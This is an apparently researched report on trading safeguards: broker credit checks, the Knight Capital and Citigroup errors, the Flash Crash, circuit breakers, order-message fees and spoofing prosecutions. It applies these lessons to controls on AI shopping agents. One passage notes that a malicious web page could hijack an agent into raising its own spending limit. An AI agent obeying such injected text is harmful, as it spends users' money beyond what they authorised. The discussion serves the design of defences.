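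The part of the rule that made brokers check credit limits took effect on 30 November 2011. In *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied 120 US stocks over the four months around that date. They found that price impact fell by between 0.004% and 0.007% of the share price, or 40 to 70 cents on a $10,000 trade, depending on how long after each trade they measured it. Effective spreads fell while realised spreads did not change, so the people trading with market makers received the whole saving. The detailed results are in the *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”*.

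The timing of trades fits the explanation too. The share of trades that accepted a new offer about 200 microseconds after it appeared fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that did so after more than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. Market makers also became slightly more likely to change their offers within a few milliseconds of a trade on another exchange.

Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of high-speed trading, quotes larger-sounding figures from what appears to be an early version of the study. Quoted spreads fell 12.5%, effective spreads 9.6%, and depth, the quantity on offer, rose 41%.

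The study's weak point is that the ban affected every US stock on the same day, leaving no unaffected US stocks for comparison. On that day, six central banks also announced cheaper emergency dollar lending, and share prices jumped. To address this, the researchers controlled for market volatility, found no similar effect around 30 November 2012, and compared smaller US stocks with Canadian stocks that did not trade in the United States. Liquidity improved more in the US group. The Canadian data were coarser and had no good matches for the largest US companies, but together these tests make the ban a fairly convincing explanation.

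Lower trading costs don't fully answer Afshar's objection. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the checks drove some speed-dependent strategies out of the market, and the firms using them presumably lost money. The SEC also applied the rule to brokers' own trading, so brokers cannot skip the checks when they compete with their customers. But they still design and operate the system their customers have to use. A retailer that sells its own shopping agent while setting the conditions for other agents would be in a similar position.

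### Knight Capital and Citigroup

Eight months after the ban took full effect, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, mistakenly sent the market millions of orders. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the error back nine years.

Knight's router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using the router's Power Peg function but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. Knight moved that counter in 2005 without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

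On the morning of 1 August, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer stopped on its own. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

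Knight's pre-trade checks were in the systems that handled customers' orders before the router, and the 212 orders were valid at that point. Knight had no check between the router and the market, such as one comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A price cap did apply to the router's orders, but not to those that customers had sent before the market opened, as they had these 212.

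The other missing control was a firm-wide capital limit that stopped orders automatically. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit of that size could have stopped the router almost at once. Knight relied instead on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy.

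Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error. Nobody acted on them, though the SEC noted that Knight had not designed them as alerts. The chief executive had signed the annual certificate that March, but its wording was defective, and none of the reviews behind it had covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

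Knight's error hurt other traders too. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Knight's trading loss was about 38 times as large. The risk of such a loss gave Knight a far stronger reason than the fine to get its controls right, but it still failed to do so.

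On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a basket worth $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, found in 2024 that the bank's controls had blocked $255 billion of the basket and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. A warning had appeared on the screen, but the trader could dismiss it without reading all of it, and the bank had no hard limit that would have rejected the whole basket. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

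Citigroup's failure is the more useful example for designers of AI agents that ask users to approve purchases. Approval protects only users who read what they approve, and users who are asked about every small purchase will stop reading. An automatic refusal is a much better safeguard against a purchase thousands of times larger than intended.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, six months before the SEC adopted its rule, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of their summary.

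Markets were already nervous about Greek debt that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the value of shares it held. E-Minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The investor's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and it sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes. In a similar sale earlier, the investor had used people as well as algorithms that took price into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

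High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. That created a feedback loop. An algorithm that aims to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 change hands. If fast traders pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 30,000, it sells 2,700, though no new long-term buyer has appeared. By 2:45 the orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

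At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-Minis trade, automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on behalf of the exchange's owner, CME Group, that just before the pause the price had dropped 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The investor's algorithm kept selling as the price recovered, until about 2:51.

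Individual stocks had a separate crisis. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or excessive risk. Each pause was sensible, but so many firms paused at once that some stocks had almost no buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at placeholder bids that market makers had posted far below the market price, some as low as one cent. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their price minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Even so, 98% of the shares that traded in those 20 minutes did so within 10% of their earlier price.

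The broker checks in Rule 15c3-5 probably would not have prevented any of this. The big sale was intentional, and nothing in the official account suggests that the investor couldn't afford it. The algorithm sent it in small pieces near the current market price. Each piece would have passed a check, because the harm came from how the pieces affected everyone else's programs. Kill switches that protect individual firms can even make such a crisis worse if they all go off at once.

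The investigators' account was also incomplete. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader with spoofing (placing orders he meant to cancel) in the same futures that day. How much he contributed is disputed.

### Whether pauses calm a market

In its response to the official report, CME Group (2010) argued that other markets should have pauses like its own. It called for uniform rules, especially for share trading, which is split among many exchanges. By then, the SEC and the exchanges had introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks. If a stock's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped nationwide for five minutes. The existing market-wide breakers had not triggered on 6 May because they required a larger fall.

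The five-second pause is an appealing example, but it's a single event, and the price might have turned anyway. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) studied the pauses that US exchanges introduced after the crash. They found that a pause tends to break a price trend and helps traders work out what a stock is worth. But it didn't calm the market, because volatility and spreads rose afterward.

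Pauses may also speed up selling before they start. An investor who expects trading to stop at a 7% fall has a reason to sell at 5%, while selling is still possible. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of it in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile, and so makes a pause more likely.

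In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that seemed to speed up selling. It paused the country's stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed them for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first day of trading, prices fell by 5%, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of the restart. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the markets closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator abandoned the scheme that night. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first pause had every reason to sell quickly.

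The design of a pause therefore matters a great deal. CME Group's pause lasted five seconds, which gave programs time to reset and buyers time to return without making anyone fear being unable to sell for the rest of the day. Traders also had little time to anticipate it.

### Carrying the controls over to AI agents

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed similar protections for markets in which AI agents deal with one another, in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They imagine two people's assistants bidding for the same holiday room, with one paying the other to give way, and expect competition to push such bargaining to speeds that people cannot follow. They cite the Flash Crash as an example of what could happen next, and fear that a crash among agents would spread to the ordinary economy if the agents' markets were closely connected to it. Since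 people often couldn't step in fast enough, the researchers want safeguards in place beforehand. One idea is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from a DeepMind team, is stricter. It proposes separating agent markets from the open internet and from real financial systems. Agents would get outside information through vetted APIs, and a person would approve each transaction before it took effect. The proposals also include tiered circuit breakers that respond more strongly as a disturbance grows. The team is writing about a large future network of agents, and its main worry is that many limited agents could together form a system with human-level general abilities before anyone recognised it. A shopping agent today would lose much of its appeal if a person had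 to approve every transaction.

Credit limits should carry over to AI agents most easily. Suppose a user gives an agent $200 to buy a keyboard, and the agent orders three at $80 each from different shops, planning to cancel two. A payment company that counted only completed purchases might approve all three orders. If it counted orders as the agent placed them, as the SEC requires brokers to do, it would refuse the third because the total would reach $240.

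Knight's experience suggests that such a limit should be checked at the last step before money moves, and outside the agent's control. Checking the user's request is not enough, because the agent may go wrong afterwards, just as Knight's router did with good orders. If the agent controlled the limit, a malicious web page that hijacked the agent could raise it.

Circuit breakers are much harder to transfer. An exchange can watch a single price for each stock, second by second, and stop all trading in that stock. Online shops have no common price for most goods and no authority that can pause them all together. Someone would have to choose another warning sign, such as a sudden jump in orders or cancellations, and decide how large a jump is abnormal, even though a popular product launch might look like a malfunction. Exchanges can also cancel the worst trades afterwards, as they did in May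 2010, but nobody can take back private information an agent has sent to a stranger.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes several layers of defence, so that one can catch what another misses. According to the paper, this works if the layers tend to fail for different reasons. Knight also had several layers, including checks on incoming orders, a monitoring screen, regular reviews and a signed certificate. They all failed on the same morning, largely because nobody had planned for a faulty router.

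Limits on each agent also don't solve the problem seen in the Flash Crash, where programs can do harm together while each stays within its own limits. Some early evidence suggests that AI agents have a related problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) simulated four settings in which users share resources, and found worse results for the group when each user had their own delegated agent than when one agent served everyone. A simulation cannot show how often this would happen in real shops or booking systems, but it suggests that an operator should watch the combined effect of visiting agents as well as the conduct of each one.

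The broker may be the hardest part to copy. A broker has its licence and its own money at stake, and it knows its customers. Nobody is clearly in that position for a shopping agent running on a customer's laptop, and the August 2026 ruling in Perplexity's favour reduced the risk that developers of such agents face from computer-crime law. An AI company or a payment firm could agree to take responsibility for agents in return for reliable access to shops. It would then need the power to refuse agents it considered too risky, and small developers would depend on its judgement, much as trading firms without a licence depend on a broker's.

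## Fees for excessive orders in Oslo, Milan, Toronto and India

Rule 15c3-5 stops orders that exceed a fund's credit limit, but a fund within its limit can send and cancel orders all day at no extra cost. Every message uses the exchange's capacity and adds to the data that brokers and regulators must store and check. Between 2009 and 2012, exchanges and regulators in India, Italy, Canada and Norway began charging for some of these messages. Most of the fees were based on the order-to-trade ratio, the number of orders, changes and cancellations a trader sends for each completed trade. The fees are useful natural experiments in limiting programs by price.

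### Why trading programs cancel so many orders

Suppose a market maker offers to buy a share at $19.99 and to sell it at $20.01. If news raises the share's value by three cents, the market maker has to replace both offers quickly. That takes four messages, two cancellations and two new orders, without a trade. If the price moves 25 times between trades, the market maker sends about 100 messages for a single trade.

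*High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) identified 68 fast market makers in Canadian shares. These traders sent an average of 33 orders per trade and accounted for almost a third of trading volume. Market makers also post offers slightly away from the best price. These offers seldom trade, but they add depth that a large buyer may need.

A fee on orders that don't result in trades makes all of this more expensive. A market maker can respond by updating its offers less often, but then it loses more money to faster programs. It can also widen its spread or offer smaller quantities.

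Some programs cancel orders for worse reasons, such as to slow down rivals by flooding an exchange with messages. A count of messages doesn't distinguish these programs from market makers, who probably send most of the messages. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) cites research on Nasdaq's Nordic market in which market making accounted for over 80% of the orders from high-frequency traders.

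### What each fee counted

The Oslo Stock Exchange announced its fee for excessive orders in May 2012 and introduced it on 1 September. Its chief executive, Bente Landsnes, said such orders cause "indirect costs that the whole market has to bear", according to The TRADE's *Norwegian bourse seeks to limit order cancellations*. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) compares such a fee to a congestion charge, which is meant more to move drivers out of the rush hour than to raise money.

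Let *M* be the number of messages that the exchange counted for a trader in a month, and *E* the number of the trader's orders that led to a trade. The fee in Norwegian kroner was

0.05 × (*M* − 70*E*),

or nothing if *M* was no more than 70*E*. A trader with 100,000 counted messages and 1,000 trades had a ratio of 100. The first 70,000 messages were free, so the trader paid for 30,000, which came to 1,500 kroner, or roughly €200 at the time.

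Oslo counted an order only if the trader cancelled it within a second, and a change only if it made a recent order worse for other traders. It ignored orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second and changes that improved the price or quantity on offer. If 40,000 of the 100,000 messages had instead been orders that stayed unchanged for two seconds, the count would have been 60,000 and the trader would have owed nothing.

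These exemptions favoured market makers. When a share's price rises, a market maker raises both its buying and selling prices. Oslo ignored the change to the buying price because it improves the market, so only the change to the selling price could count. When counting trades, the exchange also ignored executed orders worth less than 500 kroner. Otherwise a trader could have earned 70 free messages by buying a single cheap share.

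The other markets counted differently:

| Market and start date | Charge | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| India, October 2009 | Daily charge for a high ratio | Nothing |
| Canada, April 2012 | About $0.00022 for every message | Some activity of registered market makers |
| Milan, April 2012 | €0.01 per order above 100 per trade, rising to €0.025 above 1,000; at most €1,000 a day | Nothing |
| India, July 2012 | Daily charge for a high ratio | Orders not sent by algorithms, orders within 1% of the last price, market makers |
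| Oslo, September 2012 | NOK 0.05 per message above 70 per trade, reckoned monthly | Orders that stayed over a second, improvements, orders that trade at once or not at all |

Both Indian fees covered only derivatives, such as futures on individual companies' shares. Italy's market regulator, which was worried about manipulation as well as the load on the exchange's systems, requested Milan's fee. Milan calculated its ratios daily, so a firm could not offset a busy day with a quiet one, as it could in Oslo.

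Canada's charge, which applied to the Toronto Stock Exchange and its competitors, had no free allowance. The brokerage industry's self-regulator had always billed traders for the cost of monitoring the market, and in April 2012 it began dividing part of that bill according to how many messages each trader sent. By the estimate in the table, 100,000 messages cost $22. Oslo charged roughly 40 times as much per message, but only for messages above its free allowance.

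### Traders cut back over small sums

In Milan, a few firms produced most of the excess orders. Friederich and Payne describe a study by the Italian regulator, which found that only seven of the exchange's member firms had averaged more than 100 orders per trade before the fee, with one averaging almost 2,000. After the fee began, the market-wide average fell from between 30 and 200 orders per trade to 10 or less, and the fee raised almost no money.

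A maximum fee of €1,000 a day seems too small to explain such a large change. Friederich and Payne suspect that the firms feared tougher rules if they carried on as before. If so, the change in Milan combines the effects of the fee and the threat of tougher rules, and nobody can tell how much the fee alone would have achieved.

Canada's charge was small too, but traders didn't know that in advance, because each trader's bill depended on how many messages everyone else sent, and some might have left the market. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) found that total messages fell by about 30% between March and April 2012. The 94 of 3,516 trader accounts that it classified as especially message-intensive sent about four-fifths of all messages. In May, *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate* (Flanagan, 2012) reported that high-frequency traders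 were paying less than some had expected.

The evidence that Oslo's fee reduced order traffic is weaker. Jørgensen and colleagues studied 119 stocks and found an average ratio of 24.4 in autumn 2011 and 16.7 in autumn 2012. But the average had already fallen to 17.3 in the first five months of 2012, nearly all of which came before the exchange announced the fee. Between May and September, high ratios fell more than low ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

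The researchers also looked at individual traders' ratios in each stock. Ratios above 50 in May had fallen by 36% on average by September, while the others had risen by 54%. The researchers take this as evidence that traders reacted to the fee. It may be partly a statistical effect, because traders selected for an unusually high month tend to have more normal ratios later, with or without a fee. The exchange told the researchers that no trader had yet paid. The fee may have worked perfectly, or it may have affected hardly anyone, since the exchange's own count left out many of the messages in these ratios.

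### Spreads and depth after the fees

Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar stocks from France, Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium, over the two months before and after Milan's fee. They measured its effect as

(change in Italian stocks) − (change in the comparison stocks).

Spreads show why the second term matters. After adjusting for volatility and trading volume, Italian spreads rose by about 0.014% of the share price, an increase of some 8%. On its own, that looks like damage from the fee. But spreads on the comparison stocks rose by 0.021%, so the fee had no detectable effect on them. (Jørgensen and colleagues say that Milan's fee widened spreads by 15%, which does not match this result.)

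Depth, the quantity on offer, fell by about 20% at the best prices relative to the comparison stocks, and by about 30% across the five best price levels. Trades also moved prices about 45% more than before. Depth fell most for large companies, while the effect of trades on prices grew most for smaller ones. Depth also fell when Friederich and Payne added up the offers on all exchanges, so the market makers had not simply moved to rival ones.

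This is the strongest evidence that a limit on messages can drive out useful activity. The regulator had worried that much of the depth in Milan would vanish when somebody tried to trade. If so, losing that depth should not have made trades move prices more, but it did. The damage may have been temporary, though. In *When is the Order to Trade fee effective?*, Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas cite a later study by Capelle-Blancard that found no significant effect on liquidity or volatility in Milan over a longer period.

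The American exchange Direct Edge had a similar experience. In June 2012 it began penalising firms that sent more than 100 messages per trade, but dropped the scheme after three months. It told the SEC that the scheme might have discouraged traders from posting offers at several prices in less active stocks.

In Canada, Malinova and colleagues compared 248 companies' shares in March and April 2012 and found that spreads rose by 9%. They adjusted for volatility in the US market but had no comparison group. Italian spreads rose almost as much that spring for reasons unrelated to Milan's fee, so some of the Canadian increase may also have had other causes. Europe's debt crisis probably affected Italy more than Canada, so the comparison with Italy justifies only caution about the Canadian result.

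The study examined whether ordinary investors suffer from high-frequency traders, and its findings changed between versions. In 2013 Malinova and colleagues found no significant change in the spreads that retail investors paid. Those investors did lose money on their own waiting orders, which other traders could more easily exploit when prices moved. By 2018, according to Korajczyk and Murphy, a revised version found that retail investors paid significantly wider spreads.

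Large investors may have gained. Korajczyk and Murphy examined trades of at least $100,000 over the three months before and after the charge began. An investment fund usually splits such a trade into many small orders, and fast traders who spot the pattern can raise their prices before the fund has finished. The charge made it costlier to keep adjusting prices in this way. For a trade of *S* dollars, they estimated the change in cost, in hundredths of a percent, as

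3.0 − 0.98 × ln(*S*/100,000).

A $100,000 trade therefore cost about $30 more than before, while a $10 million trade cost about $1,500 less. The break-even size was $2.1 million. Only 7% of the trades in the sample were larger, but they made up about 45% of the volume. The average spread would not show this transfer from smaller traders to larger ones.

Jørgensen and colleagues found no significant harm to liquidity in Oslo. They compared stocks whose ratio had gone above 50 in early 2012 with stocks whose ratio had not, in the months before and after the fee. But their estimates are too imprecise to show that Oslo did better than Milan. In one version of the comparison, depth fell by 48,000 kroner, with a margin of error of about 100,000. Average depth in the market was 291,000 kroner, so a fall of 20% or 30%, as in Milan, is well within the margin of error.

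They also compared trading in Oslo with trading in the same shares on the largest rival exchange. Oslo's spreads improved slightly relative to the rival's, which is mildly reassuring. But if the same market makers worked on both exchanges and cut back on both, this comparison would not show it.

### India's broad fee and its selective one

India's National Stock Exchange first charged a fee for orders because a few members were sending huge numbers of them that rarely led to trades, which slowed the system for everyone else. The fee applied to every participant and every type of order. In 2012 the national regulator, worried about the growth of algorithmic trading, ordered a new fee with the exemptions shown in the table. The regulator wanted to protect the offers closest to the market price.

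Aggarwal and colleagues studied both fees over the three months before and after each one. They compared futures on 39 companies in 2009, and on 41 in 2012, with the shares of similar companies that had no futures and so faced no fee. India suited the study because almost all derivatives trading took place on one exchange, so traders had few ways to avoid the fee. Some still moved their activity from futures to the underlying shares, where the order-to-trade ratio rose slightly.

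After the broad fee, the average ratio in futures fell by about 4 from 26. The gap between the midpoint and the best price narrowed from 0.19% to about 0.13%, and depth rose by about 15%. The ratio fell most, by about 4.6, among a mixed group of traders that included retail investors and informal fund managers. Among firms trading with their own money, some of which acted as market makers, the estimated fall was 3.1, which was not statistically significant. These firms left their orders in place for longer and lost less to traders who reacted faster to price changes. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the fee removed unproductive orders that had been hindering market makers.

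The selective fee did not reduce the overall ratio. The share of orders more than 1% away from the last price fell by 13 percentage points, which suggests that traders moved these orders into the exempt zone or stopped sending them. Most measures of liquidity did not change significantly.

Depth at the five best prices rose by an estimated 15% or so after the broad fee and 13% after the selective one. The second estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero, but the two effects may still have been similar. Spreads narrowed significantly both times. The second study was also seriously complicated by the regulator's announcement, three weeks after the fee began, of new rules that would end futures trading in 23 of the 41 companies. Aggarwal and colleagues adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully remove such a large disturbance. The broad fee reduced order traffic more, but the evidence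 that it improved liquidity more is not strong.

### Whether the exemptions explain the results

Jørgensen and colleagues think Oslo's exemptions probably protected its liquidity. That makes sense, because the exemptions reward the kind of orders that market makers send. But India's 2009 fee had no exemptions, and liquidity there improved. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that India's fee was structured similarly to Milan's, where liquidity got worse. The design of the fees therefore can't explain the different results on its own.

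A better explanation may be who sent the excess orders. Friederich and Payne believe that the few firms affected in Milan were high-frequency traders who supplied much of the market's depth. In India, only the mixed group of traders cut back by a statistically significant amount, not the firms most likely to be market makers. If this explanation is right, a broad fee could help a market overloaded with useless orders but harm one where market makers send most of the orders.

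We can also learn little about Oslo's fee from India's selective fee, because the two exempted different orders. India's exemption depended on an order's price, while Oslo's depended on how long the order lasted and whether it improved the market. A program that repeatedly posted orders at the best price and cancelled each one a tenth of a second later paid nothing in India, but each of those orders counted toward the fee in Oslo.

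These studies cannot show which design is best. The five fees, from four countries, differed in size, purpose and exemptions, and the researchers measured liquidity differently. Oslo's results are too imprecise to prove that exemptions work, and Canada's lack a comparison group. In a proper test, one exchange would apply different counting rules to randomly chosen stocks at the same time.

The kinds of orders a limit counts seem to matter at least as much as the level at which it is set. Market depth fell steeply after Milan introduced its fee, even though the maximum charge was low. Oslo's fee applied from a lower ratio than Milan's and caused no detectable harm. The Indian results also show that trading programs adapt quickly to whatever a fee doesn't cover.

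### Counting an AI agent's requests

A website that limits requests with a token bucket usually counts every request alike. That is a reasonable way to protect a server but a poor way to judge whether an agent is behaving well. Suppose a delegated agent looks at 40 pages in each of five shops and then buys a keyboard from one. The other four shops each receive 40 requests and sell nothing. If shops limited requests per purchase, as an exchange limits orders per trade, they would penalise the agent for comparing prices, which is probably what its user wanted.

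The closest match to a cancelled order is a reservation that an agent makes and then drops. An agent that holds ten concert seats for a minute and releases nine keeps other customers from buying those nine during that minute, while reading the seating plan ten times puts very little load on the venue's systems. Following Oslo's approach, the venue could let agents read the plan often and charge only for abandoned holds above a free allowance. It would have to reverse Oslo's rule about time, because a long-lasting offer helps other traders but a long hold on a seat keeps other buyers waiting.

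Ratios are better than fixed caps in one respect: the allowance grows with legitimate use. An AI company whose agents make 50,000 bookings a day needs more requests than a hobbyist who makes one. A fixed cap on each company would favour the hobbyist, and a cap on each user would avoid this only if the site could tell users apart. But many useful tasks, such as checking a train time, never end in a purchase, so a ratio would need some other measure of success.

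Exemptions also need care. If a site let agents search freely but charged for opening product pages, developers would probably get as much as they could from the search results, which would be a nuisance only if searches took a lot of computing to serve. Oslo doesn't count very small trades, and shops might likewise choose not to count very small purchases, since an agent's developer could otherwise buy and return cheap items to earn a larger allowance.

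An operator also has to decide how to measure whether the limit has worked. Milan's fee looked very successful when judged by the number of orders, and its drawbacks appeared only when researchers measured how much people could buy and at what price. A shop could similarly check whether customers who use agents still complete their purchases and whether they pay more than before.

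## Spoofing: market manipulation by traders with permitted access

Pre-trade checks test whether a trader can afford an order, and fees like Oslo's discourage traders from sending too many. A trader can comply with both while sending orders meant only to mislead others. The best-known example is spoofing, which Congress banned on US futures exchanges in 2010. The law defines it as placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before it trades.

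US prosecutors charged Michael Coscia and Navinder Sarao with spoofing. Both had traded on exchanges through brokers that knew who they were. Being identifiable did not stop either of them, but it made the cases against them much easier to prove.

### How false orders move a price

An exchange's order book lists the orders waiting to trade. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, gives an example from Coscia's oil trading in its *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)*. Coscia offered to sell 17 contracts at $85.29 a barrel. A fraction of a second later he placed much larger orders to buy at $85.26, $85.27 and $85.28. The other quantities and prices in this order book are invented:

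| Price | Contracts to buy | Contracts to sell |
|---|---|---|
| $85.31 | | 10 |
| $85.30 | | 10 |
| $85.29 | | 17 (the spoofer's real order) |
| $85.28 | 100 (false) | |
| $85.27 | 100 (false) | |
| $85.26 | 100 (false) | |
| $85.25 | 10 | |
| $85.24 | 10 | |

The book shows orders to buy 20 contracts and sell 37, so buyers have no reason to hurry until the false orders raise the buying total to 320. Other traders' programs then predict that the price will rise, and one of them buys the spoofer's 17 contracts at $85.29. The spoofer cancels the 300 false orders, and the best buying price drops back to $85.25. Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, so the spoofer has earned 17 × 1,000 × $0.04 = $680 more than by selling at $85.25.

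Spoofing is risky because somebody might accept the false orders, leaving the spoofer with 300 unwanted contracts. Spoofers therefore need to cancel the orders quickly, which is much easier with a program.

Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders. Judge Ripple explained in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017) that they differ from spoofers in what they intend when they place an order. A market maker is willing to trade at the posted price and cancels if conditions change, while a spoofer never wants the order to trade.

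### Michael Coscia's two programs

Coscia had been trading for more than 20 years when he began spoofing in August 2011. He lived in the United States and was not a member of ICE Futures Europe, a London exchange, but he could trade there through a broker's direct market access. He also traded on four exchanges owned by CME Group.

Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and pump the market. The programs cancelled the large orders when a fraction of a second had passed, when the small order had traded in full, or when anyone accepted part of a large order.

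The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2013) describes one round of this trading in oil. Coscia's program offered to buy 17 contracts at $115.86, then placed three false sell orders totalling 261 contracts. It bought the 17 contracts within a quarter of a second, cancelled the false orders and repeated the trick in reverse to sell at $115.88. The round took about 0.6 seconds and made $340. Over ten weeks, Coscia made about $1.4 million.

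ICE identified the pattern with a monitoring tool, and Coscia stopped when the exchange raised its concerns with him. US and UK regulators did not fine him until July 2013, and in November 2015 he became the first person criminally convicted under the US spoofing ban. A judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

The exchanges' records were important evidence because they showed that the programs treated large and small orders differently. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. Large orders can be harder to fill for innocent reasons, so these figures alone might not have proved intent. Park's testimony and the programs' cancellation rules made an innocent explanation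 much less believable.

A fee based on the order-to-trade ratio would probably not have stopped Coscia. Ripple reports that he placed 24,814 large orders on ICE, of which 0.5% traded, and 6,782 small ones, of which about 52% traded. That comes to about nine orders for each one that traded, which is far below Oslo's free allowance and below the average for Canada's fast market makers. His ratio was low because his small orders traded so often.

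His spoofing also hurt the market beyond his direct victims. The FCA found that at least one large trading firm left ICE because of it, which made trading harder for everyone else. Yet The TRADE reported at the time that the broker who gave Coscia access might not face any penalty. If brokers are rarely penalized for their customers' manipulation, they have less reason to look for it.

### Navinder Sarao and five years of warnings

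Sarao traded E-Mini futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, much of the time from his home in west London. He traded through brokers and used commercial trading software that programmers customised for him. In *Criminal Complaint* (2015), the FBI agent Gregory LaBerta explains that every order Sarao sent to the exchange carried a "Tag 50" code that his broker had assigned him.

His main technique, which prosecutors called dynamic layering, typically involved placing five large sell orders a little above the lowest asking price. When the market moved, his program moved the orders with it, usually in under half a second, so that other traders could see them but were unlikely to trade against them. Another program added one contract to an order whenever somebody joined the queue behind it. Under the exchange's rules, this sent the order to the back of the queue, where it was least likely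 to trade.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted switching on dynamic layering about 3,653 times and making at least $12.9 million from four spoofing techniques. He used dynamic layering heavily on the day of the Flash Crash but turned it off about five minutes before the exchange paused trading. That timing is one reason to doubt he was the crash's main cause, though his false orders had been pushing prices down for hours.

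The exchange first contacted Sarao about suspicious orders in March 2009, more than a year before the crash. In March 2010 it told his broker that traders had received 1,613 messages in five minutes after trying to accept orders of his that no longer existed. The broker's compliance staff could see that he was using an automated program and told him such conduct was not allowed. Sarao apologised, saying he had been showing a friend what other fast traders did. When the German exchange Eurex asked about his orders that summer, he replied that he entered and cancelled them all by hand.

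He continued until April 2014, five years after the first inquiry, and prosecutors did not charge him until February 2015. The exchange and the brokers knew all along that the orders were his. They also noticed suspicious patterns, but they accepted his explanations or failed to follow up effectively.

Sarao's emails were especially damaging. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2015) quotes one from 2009 in which he told a programmer he wanted to "spoof" the market down. In others he complained of "getting hit on my spoofs", meaning that people had traded with orders he had hoped to cancel. He also asked for a function to cancel orders if the market came close to them.

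One of Sarao's later brokers recorded which program sent each order. According to LaBerta, these records showed that one program sent more than 99% of the layering orders and that Sarao rarely used it for anything else. His ordinary orders came from a different program. The program labels therefore showed that he used separate programs for layering and ordinary trading, which a label for the trader alone would not have shown.

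A spoofer who loses access through one broker may regain it through another. In *CFTC Takes Quick Action Against UAE Traders for Alleged Spoofing*, the National Law Review describes a trader whose broker suspended his account after CME Group discovered his trading. He allegedly opened an account at another broker and resumed the trading. Revocation works across a whole market only if brokers share the identities of people they have suspended. According to the CFTC, a court eventually barred Sarao permanently from trading.

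### Tagging orders with the firm, person and algorithm

Germany's High Frequency Trading Act of 2013 required exchanges to have rules obliging members to label orders generated by algorithms and name the algorithm used. According to BaFin's *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act* (2014), the authorities that supervise exchanges could also demand a description of a trader's strategy, even without a particular suspicion, and forbid its use. Markets Media's *Exchanges at Center of HFT Debate* reported that every algorithmic order sent to a German exchange had to carry the label from 1 April 2014.

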